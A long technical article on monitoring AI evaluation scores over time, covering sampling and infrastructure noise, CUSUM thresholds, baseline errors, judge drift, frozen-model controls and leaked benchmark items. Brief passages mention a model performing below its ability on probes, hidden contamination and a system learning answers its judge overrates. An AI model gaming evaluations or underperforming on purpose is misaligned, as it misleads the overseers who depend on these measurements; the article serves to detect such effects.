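A language model usually picks each token (a word or part of a word) at random from the likely candidates, so it may solve a task in one attempt and fail it in the next. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) measured this effect by running 12 combinations of model, agent software and sampling setting ten times each on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues. The standard deviation of the pass rate across the ten runs of each combination was 0.7 to 1.8 percentage points.

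Setting the "temperature" to zero didn't reduce the variation in these tests, although it makes a model always choose the most probable token and so should remove the randomness. In one case, two runs at temperature zero produced the same first 93 tokens and then differed in a single phrase. After that, one run searched a single file and put its fix in the wrong place, while the other searched the whole directory and solved the task.

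Rounding errors cause much of this leftover randomness. The order in which computers add numbers depends on the hardware and on how many requests they process together, and with 16-bit numbers the order affects the result. When two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny difference can change which one ranks higher. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, ran models at temperature zero on 12 hardware and batch settings. For one small reasoning model, the standard deviation of accuracy was 9 points on AIME'24, a set of 30 competition problems, and about 1 point on a set of 500 problems. With 32-bit numbers, it was close to zero on both.

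Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, found that repeating the same command changed the score on 1.3% of 25,282 test items. Switching hardware or serving software changed the score on up to 2.8%. Most of these changes cancelled out, and overall accuracy moved by at most 0.14 points. At these rates, about one task in a 50-task probe set would change score each round.

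Other disturbances affect many tasks at once. An overloaded server slows every answer, so more tasks run into their time limits. For *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026), the AI company Anthropic ran one model on the command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.0 under six settings for computing resources. Infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% of tasks under the strictest limits to 0.5% with no limits, and the pass rate rose by 6 points. A monitor keeps its resource limits fixed, so its scores should vary by less than 6 points between rounds for this reason. Anthropic also noticed that pass rates changed with the time of day but didn't measure by how much.

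In *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance and Its Implications for Research*, Tschisgale and Wulff (2026) gave a fixed version of GPT-4o the same physics problem ten times every three hours for about three months. Average performance showed no long-term drift, but daily and weekly rhythms accounted for about 20% of the variance, and the highest and lowest values of the periodic pattern were 14 points apart. The amplitudes they list imply that the rhythms together have a standard deviation of about 2.6 points. Because the study used a single problem, it can't show how much scores on a whole probe set would vary. *Agents of Discovery* (2025) found that GPT-4.1's average results were fairly stable over five days, although its responses were faster at the weekend.

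The choice of tasks also adds noise to scores. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls this "data noise" and distinguishes it from "prediction noise", which comes from different answers to the same question. Rerunning the same 50 tasks reveals only prediction noise, because the tasks don't change between runs.

### When scores vary less than the binomial model predicts

If task i has its own pass probability p_i and the results are independent, the variance of the score on n fixed tasks is

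Σ p_i(1 − p_i) / n².

Suppose that 35 of the 50 tasks are hard, with a 10% chance of a pass, and 15 are easier, with a 76.7% chance. The average is still 30%, but the variance of the number of passes is 35 × 0.09 + 15 × 0.179 = 5.83, so the standard deviation of the score is √5.83/50, or 4.8 points. The binomial model gives 6.5 points because it also includes the noise from drawing a new set of tasks. That noise has a standard deviation of 4.3 points, and 4.8² + 4.3² ≈ 6.5².

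Measured scores show the same pattern. One agent tested by Bjarnason and colleagues averaged 31.4% on 500 tasks. The binomial model predicts a standard deviation of 2.1 points for that average, but the measured value was 1.0. Another setup averaged 34.4% and solved 15.5% of the tasks in all five attempts. If every task had a 34.4% chance of being solved on each attempt, that share would be 0.5%.

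A mixture of easy and hard tasks makes CUSUM with a binomial threshold too cautious. An unchanged system reaches 21 passes in only about 1% of rounds instead of 4.8%. The guaranteed ARL still holds as long as the results within a round are independent. The guarantee requires a round's likelihood ratio to average at most 1 at the baseline. For independent tasks, that average is the product of 50 task averages whose mean is 1. Such a product can't exceed 1, and here it is 0.34.

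An evaluator who knows the real variance can detect changes faster. For normally distributed scores, the information per round is the squared rise divided by twice the variance. For a rise of 15 points, the information per round is 2.7 if the standard deviation is 6.5 points, and 4.8 if the standard deviation is 4.8 points. At a threshold of 5.3, the first-order delay falls from two rounds to about one.

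### When a disturbance moves the whole round

Suppose the task results have the binomial standard deviation of 6.5 points, and server load or tool failures add a random shift to each round's score. The shift is independent from round to round, averages zero and has a standard deviation of 4 points, which is somewhat pessimistic compared with the 2.6 points for GPT-4o. The variances add to 42 + 16 = 58 squared points, so the total standard deviation is 7.6 points.

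The effect on the ARL is easiest to derive with a normal approximation. Let δ = 15 be the rise that CUSUM is designed to detect, σ² = 42 the variance the evaluator assumes and V = 58 the true variance. A round that scores y points above the baseline contributes

L = (δ/σ²) × (y − δ/2).

If nothing has changed, L is normally distributed with mean −δ²/(2σ²) and variance δ²V/σ⁴. The threshold ln 200 guarantees an ARL of 200 only if e^L averages at most 1. With the extra variance, e^L averages about 2.8, so the guarantee no longer holds.

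A smaller multiple of the evidence still meets the condition. For a normal variable, e^(ωL) averages exactly 1 when

ω = σ²/V = 42/58 = 0.724.

Multiplying every contribution by ω also multiplies the CUSUM statistic by ω, so a threshold of ln 200 on the original scale becomes ω × ln 200 on the reduced scale. The guaranteed ARL is therefore 200^ω = 200^0.724, or about 46 rounds.

| Standard deviation of the disturbance | Total standard deviation | ARL floor at a threshold of 5.3 | Threshold for a floor of 200 |
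|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 6.5 points | 200 rounds | 5.3 |
| 2 | 6.8 | 126 | 5.8 |
| 4 | 7.6 | 46 | 7.3 |
| 6.5 | 9.2 | 14 | 10.6 |

Overshoot makes the actual ARL longer than the floor, but a 4-point disturbance shrinks it by a similar factor, from around 1,000 rounds to a little over 200. An evaluator who trusted the binomial model and lowered the threshold to 3.7 would have an ARL of about 70 rounds instead of 230.

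Adding tasks makes this problem worse. With 200 tasks, the binomial standard deviation is only 3.2 points, so CUSUM treats a 4-point disturbance as strong evidence, and the floor falls to 8 rounds.

A measured standard deviation close to the binomial value doesn't rule out a disturbance, because the mixture of easy and hard tasks lowers the standard deviation and can offset the disturbance's effect. With this mixture and a disturbance of 4 points, the total standard deviation is 6.3 points, almost the same as the binomial 6.5. An evaluator who looked only at the total would have no reason to suspect either departure from the binomial model.

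### A baseline estimated from a few rounds

The baseline of 30% is an estimate. If it comes from four rounds with binomial noise, its standard error is 6.5/√4, or 3.2 points. An unchanged system whose true rate is 33% would then score 3 points above the baseline on average, and CUSUM would accumulate that difference from round to round.

In the normal approximation, a true baseline e points above the estimate reduces the floor from 200 to 200^(1 − 2e/δ). The true value is at least one standard error above the estimate in about one case out of six. For such an error, the floors are:

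| Rounds used for the baseline | Standard error | ARL floor if the true baseline is one standard error higher |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.2 points | 20 rounds |
| 10 | 2.0 | 47 |
| 40 | 1.0 | 97 |
| 100 | 0.6 | 126 |

More monitoring rounds don't fix an error in the baseline estimate, because every round is compared with the same wrong value. Overestimating the baseline delays detection. If the true baseline is 27%, a 15-point rise takes the system only to 42%, and a CUSUM designed for 45% needs about 3.5 rounds instead of 2.1.

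A safer design treats the baseline as known only within a range. With ten baseline rounds, the evaluator could count a rate as unchanged unless it exceeds 34%, which is two standard errors above the estimate. Detecting a rise to 45% then takes about four rounds, and more baseline rounds shorten this delay.

### Tasks that always pass or always fail

*AgentLens* (2026) describes five runs of one coding agent on the same 32 test cases. The agent passed 15 cases every time and failed one every time, so all the variation in passing came from the other 16. Tasks the agent always passes can reveal only a loss of ability, and tasks it always fails can reveal only a gain.

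Suppose a probe set of 50 tasks has 10 that always pass, 30 that always fail and 10 that each have a 50% chance of passing. The average score is again 30%, but the standard deviation is only 3.2 points. A rise to 45% requires 7.5 more passes on average. Passing all 10 variable tasks every time would add only 5, so the rest must come from tasks the system has always failed.

CUSUM on the total number of passes gives such a first success the same weight as any other pass, +0.405. If the evaluator instead assumes that the task's pass rate rose from 2% to 17%, one success contributes ln(0.17/0.02) = +2.14. Using separate rates for each task would speed up detection, but the evaluator has to estimate them, and ten failures in ten attempts are compatible with a true pass rate as high as 26%. Setting the baseline to exactly zero would be a mistake because one lucky pass would then count as infinite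 evidence.

Terminal-Bench removed two tasks from version 4.0 of its benchmark because the latest models solved them in five out of five attempts. Removing such tasks makes sense for ranking models, but a monitor that is also meant to detect losses should keep some of them, along with some that the system can't yet solve.

### Rounds that depend on one another

A slow server may affect several rounds in a row. CUSUM is especially vulnerable to this because it adds up small deviations in the same direction. If neighbouring rounds have a correlation of 0.2 that fades geometrically, sums over many rounds have (1 + 0.2)/(1 − 0.2) = 1.5 times the variance they would have if rounds were independent. By the reasoning used for the disturbance, an ARL floor of 200 then falls to roughly 34. The actual drop may be smaller, because this approximation works best when evidence builds up slowly, and false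 alarms in the running example often build up over only two or three rounds.

Repeated runs of the same version can depend on one another even more strongly. Suppose a system gives nearly the same answers every time, and an update happens to help it on six of the 50 tasks without improving its wider ability. It now passes 21 tasks in every round, and each round adds 1.52, so the alarm comes in the fourth round even though the last three contained no new information. An evaluator who reruns such a version should average its results and count them as one round.

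### Two studies that compare versions task by task

Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, examined how much an update changes which tasks a model can solve. He compared Llama 3 with Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 with Qwen 3, all small models, on 2,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro. Each model answered every question ten times at a temperature of 0.7. For each question, he divided the change in pass rate by a standard error and called the change reliable if the result was above 1.96 or below −1.96. This index comes from clinical psychology, where clinicians use it to judge whether a patient has improved by more than measurement error could explain.

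Llama's overall score rose by only 1.6 points, but 11.0% of the questions reliably improved and 10.3% reliably deteriorated. Qwen's score rose by 2.8 points, with 15.3% of the questions reliably improving and 12.7% reliably deteriorating. In each pair of versions, the answers to more than half of the questions were always right or always wrong in both.

Cacioli also compared the Llama results with single answers at temperature zero, the usual way to score a benchmark. This method missed 179 (42%) of the 425 questions that had reliably changed. Of the 329 questions it flagged as changed, 83 (25%) had not reliably changed. The abstract describes this as falsely flagging 25% of unchanged items, but 83 is about 5% of the roughly 1,570 unchanged questions.

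These error rates are calculated as if the index were always right, which is doubtful for questions of medium difficulty. The index uses one standard error for all questions, including the many with no variation. By the published cut-off for Llama, a difference of two correct answers out of ten counts as reliable, but a question with an unchanged 50% chance of a correct answer would show at least that difference about half the time. Cacioli reports that even more changes counted as reliable when the standard error was allowed to vary with difficulty. The paper's figures imply 591 changed Llama questions in one place and 426 in another, so the exact rates need confirmation.

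Even with that caveat, the result matters for small probe sets. If an update really changed the scores on 21% of tasks by an average of 56 percentage points each, as reported for Llama, and in random directions, the overall score on 50 tasks would move by around 4 points without any change in overall ability. Unlike a shift caused by server load, this one would last until the next update.

Kübler and colleagues asked whether a cheaper way of running a model had made it worse. They used a one-sided form of McNemar's 1947 test, which ignores every item on which the two versions agree. If quality hasn't changed, each remaining item is equally likely to be a gain or a loss, so the number of losses is distributed like the number of heads in fair coin tosses. For example, if the versions differ on 12 of 50 tasks, with 10 gains and 2 losses, the probability of a result at least that favourable would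 be 1.9% if quality hadn't changed.

The study's best-known result is a 0.3-point drop when a 70-billion-parameter Llama model stored some intermediate results in 8-bit form. On 20,282 items, roughly 450 answers became wrong and 390 became right, which gives a p-value of 0.025. This is fairly weak evidence because the study tested 13 such variants and flagged a variant if any of three related tests gave a p-value below 0.05. The evidence for a 0.8-point drop on a smaller model was much stronger, with a p-value of about 0.00002. None of the four setups that should have left quality unchanged was flagged.

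Each study compares two versions only once, so neither is sequential. Repeating either comparison after every update would produce false alarms, just as repeating the 5% test does. An evaluator could feed the gains and losses from each round into a CUSUM. But if every round were compared with the same old run, that run's good or bad luck would affect every comparison, so the evaluator would need to rerun the old version each time.

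### What repeated and paired runs can fix

Running each task four times per round halves the prediction noise, from 4.8 to 2.4 points in the mixed probe set. If all four runs happen in the same hour, the 4-point disturbance remains, and total noise falls only from 6.3 to 4.7 points. If each run happens on a different day with an independent disturbance, total noise falls to 3.1 points. Anthropic likewise recommends running evaluations at several times and on several days.

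Small changes still take many runs to detect. Bjarnason and colleagues estimate that, at the typical noise they measured, detecting a 2-point improvement on 500 tasks takes about 9 runs per agent, and detecting a 1-point improvement takes 36.

Pairing compares results on the same tasks, which removes most of the variation due to task difficulty. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming tasks, Wang estimates that two typical models must differ by 11 points for a significant result if the evaluator neither pairs nor averages. Either step alone reduces this to about 8 points, and both together reduce it to between 2 and 4.

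A monitor with a fixed probe set and a well-measured baseline already has much of this benefit. Running the old version alongside the new one can cancel a disturbance that affects both equally, but it adds the old version's prediction noise. In the mixed example, the difference between the two versions' scores has a standard deviation of 6.8 points, compared with 6.3 for the new version's score alone. The extra run helps only when the disturbance is larger than the prediction noise of one round.

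Paired tests also require the evaluator to save the result of every task. In *The Moving Target*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) tested successive releases of four open model families on fixed sets of 200 questions. Scores changed by 8.0 points on average between releases, compared with 2.2 in a binomial simulation that assumed no change. They caution that reusing questions reduces the true noise, while errors shared across prompts increase it. They had kept only totals, so they couldn't resolve this with a paired test.

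### Calibrating the threshold on a frozen model

An evaluator can measure the noise by rerunning the probe set on one unchanged version of the system. The reruns should follow the monitor's normal schedule, since 20 runs in one afternoon would miss the daily and weekly disturbances.

One way to calculate the noise from these runs is to take the variance of the round totals. Another is to estimate each task's variance separately and add the results. Wang shows that the second estimate is far more precise, with about 500 times less variance in an example with 100 tasks and five runs. But it counts only noise that is independent across tasks. If the totals have a standard deviation of 6.3 points and the separate tasks account for 4.8, the noise shared across tasks is √(6.3² − 4.8²), or about 4 points.

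*The Resolution Hypothesis* (2026) uses a similar subtraction to separate real differences between AI agents from evaluation noise. The result was negative in 9 of 117 configurations, so noise alone could explain the differences there. An evaluator with few reruns should expect negative results too.

Three reruns are too few to estimate the standard deviation of scores reliably. If the scores are normally distributed, the true standard deviation could plausibly be anywhere from half to six times the measured one. With 20 reruns, the range narrows to 0.76 to 1.46 times the measured value. The uncertainty from three reruns applies to *Accelerate Bench* (2026), which reports standard deviations of 0.6 to 3.9 points over three rounds for eight coding agents.

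The evaluator can then use the measured noise to set the threshold by simulation, as for the Bayesian detector. Drawing from the recorded rounds preserves their actual distribution, but 20 rounds contain few extreme scores. A fitted normal distribution can supply more extreme scores, provided the real scores are roughly normal. When neighbouring rounds are correlated, the evaluator should draw blocks of successive rounds instead of single rounds.

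With the disturbance of 4 points on top of 6.5, a threshold of 7.3 restores the floor of 200 but raises the first-order delay from about two rounds to about three. To allow for the uncertainty in 20 reruns, the evaluator might choose a threshold near 11, which would raise the delay to four or five rounds. The same reruns also improve the baseline estimate.

Calibration assumes an update doesn't change the noise. *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents* (2026) had to make this assumption when it applied noise estimates from three runs of unmodified agents to modified ones. An update that makes a system less consistent could cause more false alarms even if its average pass rate stays the same. Reruns of a frozen model also can't predict later, lasting shifts in how the evaluator runs or grades the tasks.

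### The price of assuming almost nothing

An e-detector can work without a noise model because its guarantee needs only a ceiling on the average score, here 0.30. The evaluator applies the detector's factor once to the whole round's score x, which allows for any dependence between tasks within the round. At its steepest setting, the factor is x/0.30. After a rise to 45%, its logarithm averages slightly less than ln(0.45/0.30) = 0.405, because scores vary around 45%. The detector therefore gains about 0.4 per round, compared with 2.5 for the binomial likelihood ratio, and takes about 13 rounds to reach 5.3 instead of 2.

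The detector is slow because its guarantee covers extreme cases, such as a system that passes every task in 30% of rounds and none in the others. Such a system often gets a perfect score without having changed, so one can multiply the balance by only 3.33. Starting from an empty balance, the detector would need five rounds to detect even a jump to 100%. An outage that produced a score of zero would erase all the accumulated evidence.

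The guarantee also requires that the expected score, given everything seen so far, never exceed 30% while the ability is unchanged. Real systems may violate this condition. Random disturbances that average zero satisfy it, but a predictable rhythm doesn't, because scores are higher on average at quiet times. If the rhythm lifts the average to 37% at its peak, the evaluator can use 37% as the ceiling. A rise to 45% then adds only about 0.18 per round, and detection takes around 29 rounds. An evaluator who can rerun a frozen model is usually better off calibrating CUSUM, which detects the rise in three to five rounds under the disturbances considered here.

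## Did the model change, or did the measurement?

An alarm shows only that the scores have shifted. A score depends on the system's ability, but also on how the evaluator ran the task and graded the answer, and on whether the system already knew the solution. A change in any of these other conditions can last, unlike temporary noise.

In the running example, any of these events would lift the pass rate from 30% to about 45% without a gain in ability:

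- The provider of the **judge**, the language model that grades the answers, replaces it with a more lenient version. It is enough if the old judge accepted 2% of wrong answers and the new one accepts 23%.
- Someone changes the **harness**, the software, prompts and tools through which the probes run. A longer time limit or a clearer prompt may let the system finish tasks that it used to fail, and changes of this kind lie behind some published incidents with deployed models.
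- The system learns the answers to 11 of the 50 tasks. It would have solved about three of them anyway, so it gains nearly eight passes per round.

CUSUM can't tell these apart because it receives only the number of passes. The evaluator can, with a few control measurements that respond differently to each cause:

| Cause of the rise | Stored answers, graded again | Frozen older version, run again | Current version on fresh tasks |
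|---|---|---|---|
| Greater ability | no change | no change | higher |
| More lenient judge | higher | higher | higher |
| Easier harness | no change | higher | higher |
| Learned answers | no change | no change | no change |

### Grading old answers again

*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) turns the first of these controls into a sequential test. It concerns companies that use a language model as a judge to score their product's answers and alert a team when the scores fall. The team may mistake a stricter judge for a worse product and roll the product back unnecessarily, or wrongly blame the judge and let a real decline reach users.

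The main monitor uses two judges. A cheap judge scores every answer from 0 to 1, and a strong judge scores a random 30% of them to correct the cheap judge's errors. For each combination of topic and criterion, such as helpfulness in creative writing, the monitor accumulates evidence that the average quality score has fallen more than 0.05 below its healthy level.

To this Li adds an anchor set of 200 answers with human ratings, fixed before monitoring starts. After every five new answers, the current strong judge scores one anchor drawn at random. If the judge gives it y and the human rating is h, the rescaled gap is

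g = (y − h + 1)/2.

A value of 0.5 means that the judge and the human agree. The baseline is g₀, the average gap at the start, so the judge can score higher than the human raters as long as the gap stays the same.

A second evidence process tests whether the gap has moved, using two accounts for each criterion. After each anchor, the balance of the account testing for a more lenient judge is multiplied by 1 + λ(g − g₀), and the balance of the account testing for a harsher one by 1 + λ(g₀ − g). The stake λ depends only on earlier anchors. While the judge stays the same, each factor averages 1, so the gambler's argument for the sequential probability ratio test applies here too. Five criteria give ten accounts, so the process keeps the chance of ever raising a false alarm below 10% by raising an alarm only when an account reaches 100 times its starting balance.

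The product can't affect this second process, since the anchor answers and their human ratings never change. Only a change in the grading can. But a changed judge affects both processes, because the strong judge also supplies the main monitor's scores, and the main monitor may be the first to raise an alarm. The rule therefore includes a waiting period, the guard window:

- "None" if neither process raises an alarm.
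- "Judge" if the anchors raise an alarm before the main monitor does, or within the guard window after it.
- "System" if the main monitor raises an alarm and the anchors stay quiet until the window closes.

### How well the rule found the cause

Li assembled streams of 1,200 answers from two existing data sets, HelpSteer2 (answers by assistants) and TL;DR (summaries), and introduced the change after answer 300. In one experiment, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro as the strong judge and raised most average scores slightly, by at most 0.07. In the other, the same judge received a stricter grading prompt, which lowered most scores by 0.04 to 0.23. These are the verdicts with 200 anchors, using a guard window of 300 answers for the stricter prompt:

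| Change to the judge | Data | "Judge" | "System" | "None" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New model, more lenient | HelpSteer2 | 60 of 60 runs | 0 | 0 |
| New model, more lenient | TL;DR | 50 of 60 | 0 | 10 |
| Stricter prompt | HelpSteer2 | 110 of 120 | 10 | 0 |
| Stricter prompt | TL;DR | 120 of 120 | 0 | 0 |

The 60 out of 60 result is less impressive than it looks. The main monitor detects only falling scores, so a more lenient judge could hardly have triggered it. Li acknowledges that the absence of "system" verdicts is partly due to the design. A separate comparison on the same data gives a detection rate of 97%, which suggests that two of the 60 alarms came before the judge had changed.

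The stricter prompt is the real test of attribution, because it pushes the main monitor towards a false "system" verdict. In half of those 120 runs the product had also become worse. The rule counts "judge" as correct there, on the grounds that nobody should trust the main alarm until the judge has a new baseline. So in 53 of the 110 successes on HelpSteer2, a real decline went unreported for the time being. (The paper's text claims 240 correct verdicts out of 240 for TL;DR, but its table contains 120 runs.)

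When only the product got worse, the verdict was "system" in 41 of 60 runs on HelpSteer2 and 56 of 60 on TL;DR. It was "judge" in two runs on each data set, and the monitor missed the decline in the rest.

The anchors have to provide evidence about as fast as the main monitor. With only 50 anchors, scored once every 20 answers, and an artificially harsher judge, the rule detected the change but wrongly attributed it to the product in 48 of 60 runs on HelpSteer2 and 58 of 60 on TL;DR. A longer guard window helps and requires only a little extra grading. Extending it from 50 to 300 answers reduced the wrong verdicts for the stricter prompt on HelpSteer2 from 29 to 10 out of 120, but a team must then wait longer before blaming the product.

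Pass/fail grades make it easier to detect a change in the judge quickly by regrading stored answers. In the running example, the old judge would accept one of 50 stored wrong answers, and the lenient judge would accept 11 or 12. On average, the log-likelihood ratio reaches 5.3 after about 14 stored wrong answers, whereas the probe scores need about 106 tasks to reach the same value. The stored answers are more informative because the system's own successes and failures no longer add noise. An evaluator can regrade all 50 in the round that raised the alarm.

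### Two simpler monitors on the same scores

Li also ran two conventional detectors on the anchor scores. One was a z-test at the 5% level on a rolling window, repeated with every new score, which the paper describes as standard practice in industry. It raised a false alarm in 75% of the unchanged HelpSteer2 streams and 67% of the unchanged TL;DR streams. In the streams with a change, 16 of 60 alarms on HelpSteer2 and 10 of 60 on TL;DR came before the change. The problem of repeating a 5% test therefore also appears with scores from a real judge. The evidence process raised false alarms in 3% of streams.

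The other detector was the Page-Hinkley test, a relative of CUSUM, with a threshold calibrated on 60 unchanged streams. Its false alarm rates, 8% and 3%, stayed within the 10% limit. But it detected the more lenient judge in only 8% of the HelpSteer2 runs and 40% of the TL;DR runs, compared with 97% and 83% for the evidence process. It detected the stricter prompt more often, in 65% and 100% of runs.

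That result covers one version of Page-Hinkley on small shifts. A CUSUM designed for too large a change can miss a smaller one altogether, so the 8% may reflect the settings as much as the method. The comparison also places every change a quarter of the way through the stream. The evidence process uses a single betting account from the start of the stream, and Liu and colleagues found that a detector of this type became much slower when the change came late.

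The study has further limits. The anchors cover all topics together, so a change only in how the judge grades computer code may go undetected. Human standards can also change, and the old ratings are then the wrong reference until people rate the anchors again. Finally, the study simulated an unannounced update by replacing a Pro model with a Flash model, rather than observing a real one in service.

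If a learning system trains on the judge's scores, it may learn a style of answer that the judge overrates. The anchors can't reveal this, because the judge would still give those old answers the same grades while grading the new ones too high. To detect it, people have to grade a sample of the system's recent answers themselves.

### A frozen model as a control for the harness

Stored answers don't pass through the harness again, so they can't be used to detect a new time limit or a broken tool. For that, the evaluator needs a model that hasn't learned anything since the baseline, such as a copy of the system saved at that time. The evaluator runs this copy on the same tasks through the current harness and grades its answers with the current judge. If its pass rate also rises from 30% to 45%, the measurement has changed.

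Running this reference in every round doubles the number of tasks. As with the anchors, either alarm can also come first. A harness change that adds 15 points to both models gives both streams the same information per round, so the learning system's alarm will come first about half the time. The evaluator would have to wait a few more rounds before attributing the change to the system.

Rerunning the reference only after an alarm takes less compute. Four rounds on different days, with 200 tasks in all, measure its current pass rate with a standard error of about 3.2 points under the binomial model. If the baseline is well measured, a harness effect of 15 points would be more than four standard errors.

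If the evaluator has kept the old harness too, the current version can also run through that. The four combinations might give these pass rates:

| | Old harness | New harness |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen version | 30% | 42% |
| Current version | 33% | 45% |

Here the new harness accounts for 12 points of the rise and the system for 3. Each score needs to be averaged over several rounds, because even with four rounds per score, the difference between two scores has a standard error of nearly 5 points.

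The effects of changing the model and changing the harness aren't always additive. Suppose the new harness includes a search tool that the current version can use and the frozen version can't. The frozen version scores 30% on both harnesses, while the current version scores 30% on the old one and 45% on the new one. The rise depends on both changes. The system can do more than before, but only with the tool. An evaluator who wants to know what users can now achieve should count this as a gain.

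A reference model is useful only if its score can move, and one that fails every task will probably keep failing under a slightly easier harness. The reference must also stay frozen. An evaluator can guarantee this for stored weights, but not for a model served over the internet, which the provider may alter or withdraw. A flat score does not prove that ability is flat, because the model may be performing below its ability on the probes. *A Latent Variable Model with Change-Points* (Wallin, Chen and colleagues, 2024) models a similar drop in test takers who run short of time.

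### How a system comes to know its probes

The frozen copy also can't be used to detect whether the learning system has learned the answers to the probes. The copy has never trained on the probes, so its score stays at 30% while the learning system's score rises. The same would happen if the learning system had become more able.

A probe set that runs after every update has many opportunities to leak. If the system trains on records of its own use, including the evaluator's runs, monitoring adds the probes to the training data. The tasks may also reach the system in other forms. *Excess Separability* (2026) distinguishes exact copies in the training data from paraphrases, source documents without the question, and discussions of the benchmark, all of which can inflate scores. It cites a finding that searches for overlapping text miss paraphrased test items, which still raise the score.

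An evaluator can look for leaked questions before they affect the score. *BenchMarker* (2026) searches the web for each question and uses a language model to check whether the results contain it. This suits public benchmarks, but a private probe set that leaked through the system's own usage records would not appear in the search results.

Tests that try to detect memorization directly in the model give false positives because, according to *How Much Is Left Matters* (2026), models can complete some texts word for word without having trained on them. They also give false negatives, since other researchers have found that a brief stage of reinforcement learning can hide contamination from earlier training. A system that keeps learning may go through such a stage after every leak.

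### What educational testing does about learned answers

Schools and testing companies have long had to distinguish between a student learning a skill and a question becoming known to test takers. They treat detecting either event as a change-point problem.

Ye, Fellouris and colleagues (2016), in *Sequential detection of learning in cognitive diagnosis*, treat the moment a student acquires a skill as the change point. The student answers questions one at a time, and the aim is to detect mastery after as few questions as possible so that teaching can move on to the next skill. In simulations, Ye and colleagues studied CUSUM, the Shiryaev-Roberts procedure and Shiryaev's Bayesian rule as alternatives to the common practice of waiting for a fixed number of correct answers in a row. They report that these procedures can "dramatically reduce" the time to detection while controlling false alarms.

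In the running example, seven passes in a row occur by chance about once in 6,500 tasks at a pass rate of 30%. At 45%, such a run still takes about 485 tasks on average, because a single failure resets the count. A CUSUM updated after every task, with the same average run length at 30%, needs only about 100. The later *Sequential mastery detection and Bayesian learning promotion under cognitive diagnosis models* (Ye, 2017) also uses the current probability of mastery to choose the next question.

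For the question, Chen, Lee and Li (2020), in *Item Quality Control in Educational Testing*, give every item in a test's pool its own change point. Suppose a share ξ of test takers would normally answer an item correctly. Once a share π of them know the answer in advance, the pass rate rises to

ξ + π(1 − ξ).

If 60% normally answer correctly and 10% have seen the answer, the new rate is 64%.

A stronger group of test takers would also raise the pass rate, so a monitor can't rely on the raw rate. Chen and colleagues estimate the current group's ability from items that nobody has seen before, at least five per test in their simulation. They then use a standard model of test answers to predict how often a group of that ability would pass each older item. They monitor the difference between the observed and predicted rates, divided by its standard error. A general gain in ability raises both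 rates, so the difference stays near zero, whereas a leak raises only the observed rate.

Shiryaev's recursion uses the differences to compute the probability that each item has changed. The hazard applies per use of the item rather than per unit of calendar time, since an unused item can't leak.

### Deciding which items to withdraw

Earlier methods, such as the one in *A Sequential Procedure for Detecting Compromised Items in the Item Pool*, test each item separately. Chen and colleagues object that a testing company can't tell from these separate tests how many changed items remain in use. They control what they call the compound risk, the expected share of changed items among those the monitor has not flagged.

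The rule sorts the items by their probability of having changed. Starting with the safest, it keeps items for as long as their average probability stays below a limit such as 1%, and it flags the rest. Suppose that 44 of our 50 tasks each have a 0.2% probability of having leaked, and the other six have probabilities of 1%, 3%, 10%, 30%, 80% and 95%. The average over the safest 47 is 0.49%. Adding the task at 30% would raise it to 1.1%, so the rule flags that task and the two above it. Probably about one of the three flagged tasks has not leaked, which is acceptable if a flag leads only to a review.

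In simulations with 500 items, 50 of them in each test, the rule kept the median share of changed items among the unflagged ones close to the 1% limit. When the evidence was weak, this required many unnecessary reviews. The rule typically flagged about ten items after each test, and about eight of those had not changed.

A more realistic simulation had 1,001 to 3,000 test takers per test, with leaks reaching 5% to 10% of them. When the method was given how often items leak and how widely, it typically flagged fewer than three items, and the median share of false flags was zero. When it was given only plausible ranges, it flagged up to seven items, and the median share of false flags was as high as 73%. Chen and colleagues tested the method only on simulated data, and they note that real leaks may affect several items at once, which their model doesn't allow for.

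This method has much less data to work with when applied to a language model, because a round of probes yields one answer per task, while a testing company has thousands of answers to an item after one test. But a leak to a single system is also a far larger change, since the system either knows the answer or doesn't. If the system would pass a leaked task 95% of the time, five passes in a row on a task it used to pass 30% of the time are about 320 times as probable after a leak as before. If a task that the system nearly always solved leaks, the results give almost no evidence of it, but the leak also does no harm to the score.

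### Fresh tasks of the same difficulty

That method depends on items that nobody has used before, and an evaluator can use such items without the rest of the method. After an alarm, the current version attempts new items that were exactly as hard for the baseline version as the old ones. The system will pass about 45% of the new items if it has become more able, and about 30% if it has memorized the old ones.

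Comparing one round of 50 old tasks with one round of 50 fresh ones isn't reliable enough. The difference in scores has a standard deviation of 9.6 points, so a true gap of 15 points is only 1.6 standard deviations. A sequential probability ratio test on the fresh tasks alone, with pass rates of 30% and 45% as the hypotheses, is better. With 5% error rates, it takes about 60 tasks on average. If the fresh pass rate is around 37%, the system has probably both gained ability and memorized some answers, and the test will take longer.

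The fresh tasks have to match the old ones in difficulty, or an easier set could look like a gain. The simplest way is to write 150 tasks before monitoring starts and divide them at random, 50 for the regular rounds and 100 for a reserve. If the tasks vary in difficulty as they do in the noise example, scores on the two groups would still differ by chance, with a standard deviation of about 5 points. The evaluator can measure this difference by running the frozen version several times on both groups, and then adjust the two hypotheses for it. None of those runs may enter the training data.

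A task is fresh only the first time the system sees it, so a reserve of 100 will settle one alarm, perhaps two, before the evaluator has to write more. Including a few new tasks in every round, as testing companies do, would give earlier warning, but results accumulate slowly when only one system is tested. At five new tasks per round, reaching the 106 needed to detect the rise would take about 21 rounds.

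Rewording old tasks takes less work than writing new ones. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) reworded questions from MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice benchmark, and found that the accuracy of six models fell by 7.0 points on average and by 19.8 points in law and ethics. The paper takes this as evidence of memorization, although rewording can also make a question harder to understand. Testing the frozen version on the reworded questions helps here too. If its score falls as much as the current version's, the new wording is simply harder. A score that doesn't fall is only weak evidence against memorization, since a system may recognise a paraphrase and recall the answer.

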